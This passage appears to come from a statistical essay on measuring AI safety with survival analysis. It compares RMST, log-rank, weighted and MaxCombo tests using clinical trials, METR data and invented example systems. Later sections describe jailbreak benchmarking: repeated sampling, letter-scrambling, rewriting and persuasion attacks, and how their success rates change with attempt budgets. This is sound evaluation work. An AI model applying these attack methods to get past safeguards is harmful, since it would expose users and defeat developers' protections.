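If the hazard is constant (shape w = 1), the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks equals the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task. The matching task length is four hours if the hazard falls with w = 0.5, and 1.4 hours if it rises with w = 2.

For example, if METR's curve has β = 0.8 and a time horizon of one hour, a single run succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks whatever w is. But two runs both succeed on 33% of them if w = 0.8, 36% if w = 1 and 43% if w = 2. The more often the two runs have the same outcome, the more of the curve's slow decline comes from differences between tasks, and the more steeply the hazard must rise within each task.

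Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no model whose 95% confidence interval indicated a falling hazard. Among the strongest models, those with time horizons of at least 100 minutes, all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one showed some evidence of a rising hazard. But none of those ten did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

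Runs launched together may share faults, which would make them agree more often and look like a rising hazard. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. The result held for all five models in the older release, and for three of the five in the newer release that had enough such pairs. This is decent evidence against a general decline but weaker evidence for a rise. The method also assumes that METR's type of curve is right and that difficulty has the same distribution at every task length.

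### The same steps in a short and a long task

Interpreting w as the way risk changes within a task also requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Researchers can rarely test it with results recorded only at the end of each task. If success falls with length, a single survival curve will usually fit the results, as though every short task were the beginning of a longer one, even if long tasks are harder from the start.

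Zhao tested the assumption directly with chains of arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous answer. The 24-step version of each problem was identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

Zhao tested significance using each problem's difference between the two lengths. If length has no effect on the first 24 steps, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Zhao flipped the signs at random 20,000 times and compared the averages with the real one, which gave a p-value below 0.0001. The short version did better on 65 problems and worse on 17. Three further experiments on new problems gave similar results, including one with another model, gpt-oss-20b, in which the gap was 31.5 percentage points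 at lengths of 48 and 96.

Much of the effect came from the prompt, which needs longer lists of numbers for a longer chain. For Qwen3-8B, these lists added only 144 tokens (word fragments) but accounted for most of the gap. For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. The tests used arithmetic problems and two fairly small models, so the effect may differ in size in safety tests, but they show that a longer task can be riskier from early on.

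A safety test that records the turn at which each run fails has an advantage over METR's data because it measures the same run at several points. Zhao gives a way to check such data for a constant hazard within each scenario, which requires independent runs but no prefix assumption. If the hazard is constant within each scenario, the share of runs that survive 20 turns equals the chance that two runs of the same scenario both survive 10 turns.

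System C survives 10 turns in 51% of its runs. If all its scenarios were alike and had a constant hazard, 0.51², or 26%, of runs would survive 20 turns. The actual figure is 41%, so the hazard appears to fall. When the tester runs every scenario twice, both runs survive 10 turns in 41% of scenarios, as we would expect if the apparent fall came entirely from the mix of scenarios. If fewer than 41% of runs survived 20 turns, the hazard in at least some scenarios would have to be higher in the second 10 turns than in the first.

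In Zhao's first arithmetic experiment, the share of runs correct to step 48 was about 50 percentage points below the chance that two runs were both correct to step 24, so risk rose within runs in that test. A tester comparing two AI systems could run this check on each before deciding why their hazard ratio changes.

### RMST and the mix of scenarios

RMST doesn't require a constant hazard ratio, so it is a valid average whatever makes the ratio change. It can't identify the cause, because the same survival curve gives the same RMST whether risk falls within individual runs or only on average across the remaining runs, as the riskier ones fail first.

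The hazard ratio also depends on which scenarios the tester includes. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the later one. If we draw straight lines between the published rates, the restricted mean time lost over 15 attempts rises from about 0.15 attempts to about 0.37. Between the two cards, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so the added scenarios may not explain the whole increase. But a reader who compared one model's July result with another's later result could easily mistake a change in the test for a difference in safety.

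This dependence is easier to handle than the hazard ratio's, because the RMST of a mix is the weighted average of the RMSTs of its scenarios. With a limit of 20 turns, System C's RMST is 4.94 on easy scenarios and 18.21 on hard ones, while System D's is 2.50 and 16.62. When half the scenarios are easy, C lasts 2.02 turns longer on average. An operator who expects only a tenth to be easy can recalculate the difference as 0.1 × 2.44 + 0.9 × 1.59, or 1.67 turns. If one system did better on easy scenarios and the other on hard ones, a different mix could change which one the operator should choose.

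Pooled hazard ratios don't average in this way, which is why the ratio for C and D could fall below 1 even though it was 2 in every scenario. Operators whose users differ from those in the test will therefore find the RMST for each type of scenario more useful than a single figure for the whole test.

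## Which test detects real differences more reliably?

Suppose a tester runs Systems A and B 200 times each. On a 20-turn budget, typical results show a real difference only in the RMST test, with a p-value of about 0.02, compared with about 0.8 for the log-rank test. On a 50-turn budget, only the log-rank test detects a real difference, with a p-value of about 0.001, compared with about 0.24 for RMST.

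Actual results would vary around these values. If the tester repeated the comparison many times, the RMST difference would be significant in about 62% of repeats at 20 turns and 22% at 50 turns. The log-rank test would be significant in about 6% of repeats at 20 turns and 90% at 50 turns.

These percentages are the power of each test, its chance of detecting a real difference. A reliable test should also rarely find a difference between equally safe systems, and its estimate should mean the same thing in another study. RMST estimates are clearly easier to compare across studies, because the difference in RMST up to turn 20 is the same quantity in every test that lasts at least 20 turns, whereas the fitted hazard ratio of A to B changes with the budget and with the number of runs that break off early.

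### False positives

Both tests have about the right rate of false positives. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,608 kinds of clinical trial, 2,500 times each, using a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. When both groups had the same constant hazard, the log-rank test wrongly found a benefit in 2.55% of trials and the RMST test in 2.38% to 2.46%, depending on the time limit.

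This result doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine, so it should carry over to AI tests of a similar size. But these trials had at least 300 patients. *Detecting Early and Late Divergences in Survival Curves Using Nonparametric Effect Measures* (Langthaler, Ma and Beck, 2026) simulated the log-rank test with only 30 subjects per group and a two-sided level of 5%. The test's false positive rate was between 4.8% and 6.5%, which is close to the variation around 5% that chance alone would produce in 1,000 repetitions.

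### When hazards are proportional

The log-rank test is the best choice when the hazard ratio is constant, so RMST can at most equal it. Statisticians have disagreed about how much power RMST loses. In *Efficiency of Two Sample Tests via the t-Mean Survival Time*, Tian, Fu and colleagues (2016) calculated that a cancer trial with a constant hazard ratio of 0.7 would need an 8% larger sample with RMST (641) than with the hazard ratio (593). Freidlin and colleagues found a much larger loss.

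Magirr, Wang and colleagues (2024) explained the disagreement in *Efficiency of Nonparametric Superiority Tests Based on Restricted Mean Survival Time*. They simulated three-year trials with a hazard ratio of 0.67 and varied how common events were and how quickly patients joined. Patients either all joined at the start (instant recruitment), which gave each of them three years of follow-up, or joined over two and a half years (slow recruitment), which left many with only a short follow-up.

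| Events in treatment group within 3 years | Recruitment | Power of RMST | Power of log-rank | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Instant | 79% | 88% | 0.77 |
| 10% | Slow | 69% | 69% | 1.00 |
| 80% | Instant | 88% | 90% | 0.93 |
| 80% | Slow | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

A relative efficiency of 0.77 means the log-rank test needs 77% as many patients as the RMST test for the same power. Tian and colleagues assumed slower recruitment, while Freidlin and colleagues assumed that everyone was followed for the full three years.

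Most AI tests resemble the first row of this table, because every run can continue to the end of the budget and safety failures are often rare. The reassuring results from cancer trials therefore don't apply to them, and an AI tester who uses RMST when hazards are proportional may need about 30% more runs.

The reason is that the two tests give different weights to the same failures. With a limit of 20 turns, preventing a failure at turn 2 adds up to 18 turns to a run, but preventing one at turn 19 adds only one. In the RMST test, a failure's weight is therefore roughly proportional to the number of turns left before the limit. If failures are rare and no runs break off early, the log-rank test gives every failure almost the same weight, which is ideal for a constant hazard ratio. Tian and colleagues' general formula then simplifies to:

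relative efficiency = (average RMST weight)² / (average squared RMST weight)

Both averages are over the failures. If the hazard is constant, failures are spread evenly over the run, so their weights fall evenly from 1 to 0. The average weight is 1/2 and the average squared weight is 1/3, which gives a relative efficiency of 0.75. If the hazard rises in proportion to the turn number, the relative efficiency falls to 0.67. But if all the failures come in the first fifth of the run, as they nearly do in some AI tests, the relative efficiency of RMST is above 0.99.

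A and B have proportional hazards for the first five turns, with a ratio of 3. On a five-turn budget, the typical z is 4.4 for the log-rank test and 3.7 for RMST. The z for RMST rises to 4.1 if failures at turn 5 itself are counted, which the usual definition of RMST ignores.

### When the difference comes early or late

RMST's extra weight on early failures makes it better at detecting a difference between systems that appears mostly at the start and worse at detecting one that appears mostly at the end. Magirr and colleagues say this is broadly agreed and illustrate it with two drug trials. In LEADER, a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide, the benefit slowly faded, and the z statistic was 2.63 for RMST and 2.53 for the Cox model, whose test is nearly equivalent to the log-rank test. In POPLAR, a lung cancer trial in which the benefit grew with time, the z statistic was 2.24 for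 RMST and 2.75 for the Cox model.

The loss can be much larger in an AI test. Suppose Systems E and F both have a hazard of 0.01 for the first 15 turns. E's hazard stays the same, while F's jumps to 0.05 for turns 16 to 20, perhaps because F handles long conversations badly. By turn 20, 82% of E's runs survive, compared with 67% of F's. With 200 runs of each system, the log-rank test gives a typical p-value of 0.001. A test of RMST with a limit of 20 turns gives about 0.5, because F's extra failures shorten its runs by only 0.3 turns on average.

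A tester who expects such late failures could compare the two survival percentages at turn 20, which gives a z of about 3.5. Klinglmüller and colleagues similarly found in simulations that comparing survival at 24 months was sometimes as powerful as the log-rank test when a treatment had a delayed but strong effect.

Some simulations seem to contradict the rule about late differences. Jiménez found that RMST and the log-rank test had very similar power for delays of up to four months, and also for benefits that faded or reversed. Huang, in *Kaplan-Meier based Methods to Address Non-Proportional Hazard Issues*, even found RMST more powerful for some late differences. He simulated trials with 300 patients, 5,000 times for each pattern:

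| Pattern | Power of log-rank | Power of RMST |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit for 3 months, then a constant hazard ratio | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| No benefit for 5 months, then some benefit, then almost no deaths on treatment | 46.9% | 53.3% |
| Early benefit that later reverses | 57.1% | 56.0% |
| Early harm, then very few deaths on treatment | 48.9% | 68.6% |

*Comparison of the restricted mean survival time with the hazard ratio* (Huang and Kuan, 2018) also reports that RMST performs better when survival curves separate late, provided the time limit is close to the end of the observed curves.

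Staggered recruitment probably explains much of this. Patients who join a trial late have little follow-up when it ends, so few are at risk at long follow-up times, and the log-rank test gives those times little weight. The RMST weights don't depend on censoring. In the patterns with almost no late deaths on treatment, the gap between the survival curves also stays wide for a long time, which makes the difference in RMST much larger. An AI test in which every run can reach the budget doesn't have this shortage of late data, so Huang's results may not apply to it, and the comparison of E and F is probably a better guide.

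The time limit also affects RMST's power. Klinglmüller and colleagues found that RMST had much less power than the log-rank test in most of their scenarios, but they calculated RMST only up to 24 months, while many of their trials lasted considerably longer. Jiménez and Huang set the limit at or near the end of the data. RMST came close to the best tests in about a quarter of Klinglmüller and colleagues' scenarios. In all of these, median survival in the control group was six months, so most deaths happened before the limit. In most of their non-proportional scenarios, the benefit also grew with time, which is the pattern least favourable to RMST.

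### When the curves cross

With an RMST limit of 38 turns, the areas between A's and B's survival curves before and after they cross cancel almost exactly. A tester who chose that limit would typically find no difference in RMST, however many runs they made. The log-rank test would give a z of about −2.2, in A's favour.

There is also a cutoff, at about 21 turns, where the log-rank test has little power to detect the difference between A and B. The test compares hazards among the runs still going, so the comparison shifts towards A from turn 6, when A's hazard drops below B's. But A's early failures keep its survival curve below B's until turn 19. Between those turns, B's lead in RMST keeps growing while its early advantage in the log-rank test shrinks. This is why RMST detects the difference more reliably at 20 turns and less reliably at 50.

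Tian and colleagues give a clinical example similar to the 20-turn test. A trial compared low and high doses of dexamethasone in 445 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Patients on the low dose seemed to survive longer, but the hazards appeared to cross. The p-value was 0.04 for RMST and 0.47 for the hazard ratio. Tian and colleagues calculated that a new trial with the same survival pattern would need 564 patients per group using RMST and 2,392 using the hazard ratio.

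Klinglmüller and colleagues simulated the opposite order, with early harm followed by a strong benefit. As the hazards crossed later, RMST lost power and the log-rank test gained it. This is partly because they kept the difference in median survival fixed, so a later crossing required a stronger benefit afterwards. But like A and B, their results and the myeloma trial show that knowing the curves will cross isn't enough to choose a test. The tester would also need to know when they cross relative to the end of the test.

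### Weighted log-rank tests

Weighted log-rank tests multiply the difference between actual and expected failures at each turn by a weight before adding them up. The most common weights are from the Fleming-Harrington family:

weight = S(t−)^ρ × (1 − S(t−))^γ

Here S(t−) is the share of all runs, from both systems, that have not failed before turn t. With ρ and γ both 0, every weight is 1 and the test is the ordinary log-rank test. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0, the weight is highest at the start and falls as runs fail. With ρ = 0 and γ = 1, it starts at 0 and rises. The typical z-values for A and B are below, with positive values meaning that A looks less safe:

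| Budget | Log-rank | RMST | Early-weighted log-rank | Late-weighted log-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 turns | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | −2.8 |
| 50 turns | −3.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −6.3 |

The early-weighted test is disappointing at 20 turns, even though A and B differ so much at the start. About a third of the runs have failed by then, so the weight has fallen only from 1 to 0.68. If only 2% of runs failed, the weight would fall only to 0.98 and the test would be almost identical to the ordinary log-rank test, so it would add little when failures are rare. RMST's weights, by contrast, fall to zero at the time limit however few runs fail.

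More seriously, the late-weighted test can favour the worse system. On an 18-turn budget, A's survival curve is below B's at every turn, so A is worse for every operator whose runs end within the budget. Yet the late-weighted test gives a typical z of −2.3, which is significant in A's favour, because it gives almost no weight to A's early failures and much more to the later turns, when A's hazard is lower. Klinglmüller and colleagues warn that, in general, a significant result from an arbitrarily weighted test doesn't imply that the apparently better group has higher survival at any time.

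Magirr and Burman designed a modestly weighted log-rank test to avoid this problem. Its weight is 1/S(t−), which starts at 1, rises slowly as subjects fail, and stops rising at a time fixed in advance. The test controls the false positive rate whenever the new treatment's survival is equal to or worse than the control's at every time. In Klinglmüller and colleagues' simulations, it was moderately more powerful than the ordinary log-rank test when benefits were delayed, and it lost little power when hazards were proportional.

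MaxCombo is for researchers who don't know in advance which pattern to expect. It calculates several weighted log-rank tests, usually the ordinary, early, middle and late versions, and uses the most extreme result. Picking the most extreme of four results would produce too many false positives without a correction, so the p-value is calculated from the joint distribution of the four statistics, which accounts for the correlation between them. This correction reduces power somewhat, but less than treating the tests as independent would.

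Klinglmüller and colleagues found MaxCombo the most robust test because its power was never far below that of the best test. Its false positive rate was 2.61% against a target of 2.5%. The ordinary log-rank test was among the most powerful in most scenarios, but a weighted test was considerably better in about a fifth of all scenarios.

For A and B, a two-sided MaxCombo test would typically be significant at all three budgets. At 20 turns, even multiplying the smallest p-value by four, a crude correction, gives about 0.02. But the result comes mainly from the later turns and favours A, whose runs last 1.55 turns less than B's on average over the same period. MaxCombo is therefore good at detecting whether two systems' hazards differ, but a poor guide to which system is safer.

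A tester may also want to compare a new model with the published survival curve of an old one. In *One-Sample Survival Tests in the Presence of Non-Proportional Hazards*, Szurewsky, Yin and Le Teuff (2025) adapted RMST and MaxCombo to trials that compare a single group with a fixed baseline. Their version of MaxCombo was more powerful than the corresponding log-rank test in every scenario they considered. But the method treats the baseline curve as exactly known, and they warn that uncertainty about it can matter a lot. This would be a problem if the old model had been tested only 20 times.

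### Measuring early and late differences together

Langthaler and colleagues propose a test with two parts, so that early and late differences can't cancel each other out. The first part, θ, is the chance that a randomly chosen subject from the treatment group outlasts a randomly chosen subject from the control group, with ties counting as half. If the groups are the same, θ is 0.5.

The second part compares early and late failures by splitting the treatment group at its median survival time and calculating the same chance for each half. If the treatment and control groups are the same, subjects in the early half outlast a random control subject 25% of the time, and those in the late half do so 75% of the time. The contrast between the halves is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A lower value means the treatment group does relatively better early than late.

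Langthaler and colleagues applied this to a trial of whole-brain radiotherapy for melanoma that had spread to the brain, where an ordinary log-rank test had given a p-value of 0.89. Patients in the early half of the radiotherapy group had a 32% chance of outlasting a random patient in the other group, and those in the late half had a 72% chance. The contrast was 0.40, which suggests an early benefit that later faded or reversed. But its confidence interval (0.29 to 0.51) included 0.5, so they treat the finding as descriptive.

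In simulations by Langthaler and colleagues with 100 subjects per group and 90% observed events, the new test had 69% power when the curves crossed in the middle, compared with 21% for the log-rank test. When hazards were proportional with a ratio of 1.5, the new test had 61% power and the log-rank test had 79%. An older two-stage test, which tests for crossing hazards only if the log-rank test is not significant, had more power than the new test in both cases, with 91% for crossing curves and 69% for proportional hazards. The comparison did not include RMST or MaxCombo.

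The new test's reliability also depends on how the analyst estimates uncertainty. Resampling each group separately gave false positive rates of up to 18% in small groups of unequal size. Pooling the groups before resampling mostly fixed this, but it requires both groups to have the same pattern of censoring. Giving both groups the same budget meets this requirement if few runs break off early.

Rare failures are a bigger obstacle for AI tests. The median exists only if the treatment group's survival falls to 50%. Neither A's nor B's survival falls that far within 20 turns, and only B's does by turn 50. Langthaler and colleagues note that the split can be at another percentile chosen in advance, such as the time by which 10% of runs have failed. But most runs would still have no observed failure time, which makes the part after the split hard to estimate.

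### The case for keeping the log-rank test

The statisticians Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn reviewed these alternatives for cancer trials and concluded that RMST and weighted tests can be "useful secondary analyses". According to Jiménez, who quotes them, they want more convincing evidence that the new methods would help develop effective treatments before trials stop using the log-rank test for their main result. They argue that a single summary often can't reflect a treatment's whole effect. Supporters of the log-rank test also object that RMST depends on the chosen time limit.

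Jiménez replies that the log-rank test has a time limit too, because it can use only the period in which both groups still have patients at risk. Tian and colleagues also call it a misconception that a hazard ratio can use all the data from a trial. The reply is fair, but the limits differ in practice because a researcher has to choose τ, and a bad choice can waste data. When Magirr and colleagues let the log-rank test use an extra half-year of follow-up beyond the RMST limit, the efficiency of the RMST test relative to the log-rank test fell from 0.77 to 0.66 in their least favourable case. An AI tester can avoid this loss by setting τ equal to the budget.

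Magirr and colleagues accept that using RMST can reduce power but don't conclude that trials should prefer the log-rank test. They see good reasons to use a measure that doesn't assume proportional hazards, and think researchers should plan for the reduced power. Reduced power is a stronger objection in medicine than in AI testing, because recruiting 30% more patients can add years to a trial, while running a chat model 30% more times may take an afternoon. But Freidlin and Korn's concern about power still applies to long agent tasks and attacks by paid human testers.

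Drug regulators still accept the log-rank test and the hazard ratio, even when hazards are clearly not proportional. Klinglmüller and colleagues, some of whom work for the Austrian and German regulators, call them the current standard. They reviewed the European Medicines Agency's public reports and found 16 applications, mostly for cancer drugs, in which non-proportional hazards had been a concern. Magirr and colleagues cite 2023 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of the move away from model-based measures. But that move has mainly affected continuous and yes-or-no outcomes, and time-to-event trials still commonly assume proportional hazards.

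One of the European reports covers a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab in 419 patients with oesophageal cancer. Survival was at first lower with nivolumab than with chemotherapy, and the curves crossed after about five months. The main analysis nevertheless used a single hazard ratio, 0.77, with a log-rank p-value of 0.019. Klinglmüller and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published curves and applied several tests. The one-sided p-value was 0.011 for the ordinary log-rank test, 0.007 for MaxCombo, 0.055 for the early-weighted test and 0.001 for the middle-weighted test. Because the choice of test can change the result this much, AI testers should name their main test before the first run.

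## How does the time limit change the answer?

System B has the higher RMST for any limit up to 37 turns, and System A has the higher RMST from 38 turns on. The survival curves cross earlier, near turn 19, so for limits between 19 and 37 turns, more of A's runs are still going at the limit, but B's runs last longer on average.

| Limit or budget | Survival, A minus B | RMST, A minus B | Fitted hazard ratio, A to B |
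|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | −17.0 points | −0.37 turns | 3.00 |
| 10 turns | −10.1 points | −1.08 turns | 1.72 |
| 20 turns | +1.3 points | −1.55 turns | 1.05 |
| 38 turns | +15.8 points | +0.02 turns | 0.72 |
| 50 turns | +22.2 points | +2.28 turns | 0.63 |

The RMST ranking reverses later than the survival ranking because the difference in RMST is a running total of the gaps between the survival curves. B's survival is higher up to turn 18, by which point its RMST lead has grown to 1.56 turns. A's survival is higher from turn 19, but only slightly at first. Raising the limit by one turn initially gains A only 0.003 turns, rising to about 0.15 turns by turn 37, when A has made up B's lead. If two survival curves cross once, any reversal in the RMST ranking comes after the crossing, and it may not come within the budget. In a 30-turn test, for example, 65% of A's runs and 55% of B's would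 survive to the end, but B's RMST would still be a full turn higher.

The fitted hazard ratio also crosses 1 at a budget of about 21 turns, which reverses the comparison. RMST depends on a limit too, but that limit is stated, so an operator can check whether a 20-turn limit, for example, is close to the length of a real conversation.

Analysts can also set a time limit for a hazard ratio. *Individual patient data network meta-analysis*, which compares treatments for a cancer of the nose and throat, ended follow-up at five years for its hazard ratios to match a five-year RMST. This removes the effect of different budgets, but the hazard ratio still depends on how many runs break off before the limit.

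### Rules for choosing the limit

The best basis for τ is how long people will use the system. *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* recommends setting the limit in advance for clinical reasons, though it notes that many researchers use the longest follow-up. For a chat system, the equivalent would be something like the length that covers nearly all real conversations. For an agent, it could be the longest job the operator allows. Bogdanov and colleagues set τ to their budget of 20 steps, which is convenient but does not indicate how long anyone would use such an agent.

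One limit may not suit every use. The nasopharyngeal cancer analysis used a ten-year limit for its main result and a five-year limit as a check, because doctors cared about both. The median follow-up was 7.4 years, so the ten-year figures, unlike the five-year ones, needed some extrapolation.

The data also limit τ, because a comparison without extrapolation can't go past the shorter of the two follow-ups. *Challenges of modelling approaches for network meta-analysis of time-to-event outcomes* had to use 18 months for a whole set of melanoma trials because follow-up in one of them went no further. AI tests from different developers have the same problem. If one model has a published 8-turn test and another a 50-turn test, the comparison has to stop at turn 8, where it would favour systems like B.

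In his simulations, Jiménez set the limit to the smaller of the two groups' longest observed times. With a fixed budget and few interruptions, this is the budget. He also mentions using the smaller of the two groups' last event times, which would be a poor choice for AI tests. If the safer system failed only once, at turn 2, the limit would be two turns, and the comparison would ignore nearly all the evidence that the system was safer.

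The rule for choosing the time limit determines which of A and B has the longer restricted mean survival time, but in other cases it barely changes the estimated difference. *Bayesian analysis of restricted mean survival time adjusted for covariates using pseudo-observations* (2025) applies five rules to one dataset and gets limits from 4.6 to 6.7 years. The estimated difference stays between 0.56 and 0.62 years, although its interval widens from 0.25–0.92 to 0.10–1.08 years.

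A tester can't always fix the time limit τ in advance, for instance if nobody knows how long the runs will last before faults interrupt them. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the empirical choice of the time window* that the usual inference can still work when τ comes from the data. Under a mild condition on censoring, τ can be as long as the longest follow-up in the study. This result applies when the extent of the data determines the limit, and doesn't permit a tester to calculate the difference at many limits and report the most impressive one.

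### Trying several limits

If a tester ran two identical systems 200 times each and compared them at every limit from 5 to 50 turns, at least one difference would be "significant" about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The figure isn't higher because neighbouring limits use mostly the same failures, so their results tend to agree.

An analyst can instead show every limit at once by plotting the difference in RMST against τ, as Royston and Parmar suggested. Zhao, Claggett and colleagues added a simultaneous confidence band in 2016. A 95% simultaneous band has a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval has that chance of containing the true difference at only one limit. A reader can therefore use the band to find the limits where the difference excludes zero without inflating the false positive rate.

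weightedsurv's *weightedrmst methodology*, the guide to a piece of statistical software, explains how to build the band. The software multiplies each failure's contribution to the estimate by a random number, which produces a simulated error at every limit. It does this perhaps 1,000 times and records the largest error each time, measured in standard errors. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below replaces the usual 1.96.

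That value is about 2.3 for A and B, with 200 runs of each and limits from 5 to 50 turns. A typical band would exclude zero, in B's favour, for limits up to about 19 turns and include zero at every longer limit. The tester could then report that B is better for short conversations and that the test doesn't settle which is better for long ones. This is more useful than a single RMST at either 20 or 50 turns.

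The curve's slope at any time limit is the gap in survival at that point. If the curve flattens out, the survival gap has closed, and if it gets steeper, the gap is still growing. For A and B, the curve falls until turn 19, where the survival curves cross, then rises and passes zero just before turn 38.

Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen (2022), in *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values*, give an example with crossing survival curves. A trial in multiple myeloma compared a transplant of the patient's own cells with the same transplant followed by one from a donor. The donor group had lower survival at first, but the curves crossed at about 33 months. At 96 months, the donor group's survival was 13 percentage points higher (p = 0.03), but its RMST was only 4.4 months longer (p = 0.27) because the early deaths lowered it. As the time limit increased,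 the difference in RMST went from about zero to negative to positive, and its confidence band included zero throughout.

One method extends pseudo-observations to several time limits at once, which lets the analyst adjust the whole curve for characteristics such as age. Five to ten limits are usually enough. In simulations with 200 or 400 patients per group, the confidence bands contained the true curve 93% to 95% of the time. An AI tester could use the same method to adjust for scenario difficulty.

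### Letting the data choose the limit

*Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (Sun, Schaubel and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) proposes choosing the limit where the difference in RMST is largest relative to its standard error. A short limit can miss a late benefit, while a long one adds noise, and researchers often don't know in advance which problem they will have. The method corrects for the search over limits, so it avoids the extra false positives that come from trying several informally.

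The correction makes almost no difference if the researchers list a few candidate limits beforehand. In a large enough sample, the procedure picks the same candidate nearly every time, so the result is nearly the same as if they had fixed that limit from the start. When the groups are identical, no candidate is best, so a small penalty favours a default. Sun and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of between n^(1/4) and 2n^(1/4) candidates for n subjects, or four to nine limits for 400 runs.

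In simulations of 300 to 1,000 patients, this version had the best power across a range of patterns. Sun and colleagues also reanalysed a pancreatic cancer trial with 866 patients. The survival curves separated clearly in the first 18 months. The log-rank test found no significant difference, but the adaptive method found a benefit.

For a safety test, I would be wary of the method's aim, which is to find the difference that is easiest to detect.

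With a 50-turn budget, the ratio of the difference between A and B to its standard error is largest at a limit of 7 turns, where B is ahead by 0.69 turns. With a 100-turn budget, the ratio is about 4.2 in B's favour at 7 turns and 4.4 in A's favour at 100. Leaving aside the penalty, the method would be nearly as likely to declare one system better as the other. The method is good for establishing that two systems differ, but operators should choose a limit based on how the system will be used.

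### Success within K attempts

Most published jailbreak tests report the success rate within K attempts, 1 − S(K), instead of a mean time. This rate also depends on a limit, K, and does not reflect when each success came.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much K matters. In one experiment, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 100 times, unchanged, a judging model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

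Rankings can also reverse. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 responses per request, while the story attack could use only one. When both were limited to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. They recommend that testers give every attack the same number of responses.

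The comparison depends on K even when the budgets are equal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with the same number of attempts. ADV-LLM, which adds a machine-written ending to the request, did better on the first attempt. An attack that randomly changes letters and capitals had overtaken it by the 15th. By 1,000 attempts, the success rates were 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for the random changes.

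Feng and colleagues explain this by differences in difficulty between requests. If the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across requests, then after many attempts N the share of requests still holding out is approximately:

S(N) ≈ C × N^(−α)

C and α are constants for a given attack and model. The attack with the larger α eventually has the higher success rate, no matter how low it starts. Between 200 and 1,000 attempts, the share holding out fell from 17% to 7% with random changes, but only from 33% to 25% with ADV-LLM.

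### How much worse is an early failure?

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but give less credit for slow successes. Their reason is that every extra call to the model gives its defenders another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one that needed K extra calls out of a maximum of N scores:

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

RMTL is also a discounted success rate. A run that fails at turn k loses τ − k turns, so dividing RMTL by τ gives the average of 1 − k/τ over the runs that fail, with 0 for the rest. The three measures differ only in how much a failure counts at each point:

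| When the failure comes | Success within K | Menon and Cheng | RMTL/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| At the end | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each column reflects a judgement about harm. RMTL counts one failure at the start as equal to two halfway through, while Menon and Cheng's score counts a failure at the start as only slightly worse than one at the end. Their discount curve doesn't quite fit the reason they give for it. If defenders had the same chance of catching an attack at every call, the discount would grow fastest at the beginning, but theirs grows fastest at the end.

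The size of the discount can also change which attack ranks higher. On Mistral-7B, PAIR, which revises its prompt over 20 rounds, succeeded on 31% of requests, and PAP, which makes a single attempt at persuasion, succeeded on 25%. The discount lowered PAIR's score to 24.8% and left PAP's at 25.0%. With a factor of 0.19 instead of 0.2, PAIR would have stayed ahead. PAIR's scores are exactly 0.8 times its success rates on all three models tested, so every success got the full discount. The scores therefore reflect the 20 rounds that PAIR always ran and don't show when it first succeeded.

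### When to use survival at a deadline

Survival at a deadline is the better measure when a failure does the same damage whenever it happens and every run goes the full length. If an agent has a 50-step job and might delete a company's database, the company cares about S(50) much more than whether the deletion comes at step 5 or step 45. The same is true of an attacker who can send 1,000 attempts in parallel, because their order doesn't matter.

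RMST is more suitable when each failure-free turn has value, or when runs in real use stop at different points. If conversations were equally likely to last any number of turns from 1 to 20, a failure would occur in 26% of those with A and 19% of those with B, even though the two systems have nearly equal survival at turn 20. These percentages are RMTL/τ, counting the failing turn as lost, as Talokar and colleagues do.

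An operator with records of real conversation lengths can average the failure percentages over those lengths instead of choosing τ. For example, if some conversations last 5 turns and the rest last 50, A has fewer failed conversations only when more than 43% of all conversations are long. This assumes that people who hold long conversations are no more likely than others to provoke a failure at any given turn.

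## What can be said when few runs fail?

A well-defended system may fail in few or no runs before the budget ends. Suppose that two systems, G and H, have constant hazards, and that 1% of G's runs and 2% of H's fail within 100 attempts by an attacker.

| | System G | System H | Ratio, H to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail within 100 attempts | 1% | 2% | 2.00 |
| Hazard per attempt | 0.0100% | 0.0202% | 2.01 |
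| RMST to 100 attempts | 99.50 | 99.01 | 0.995 |
| RMTL to 100 attempts | 0.50 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

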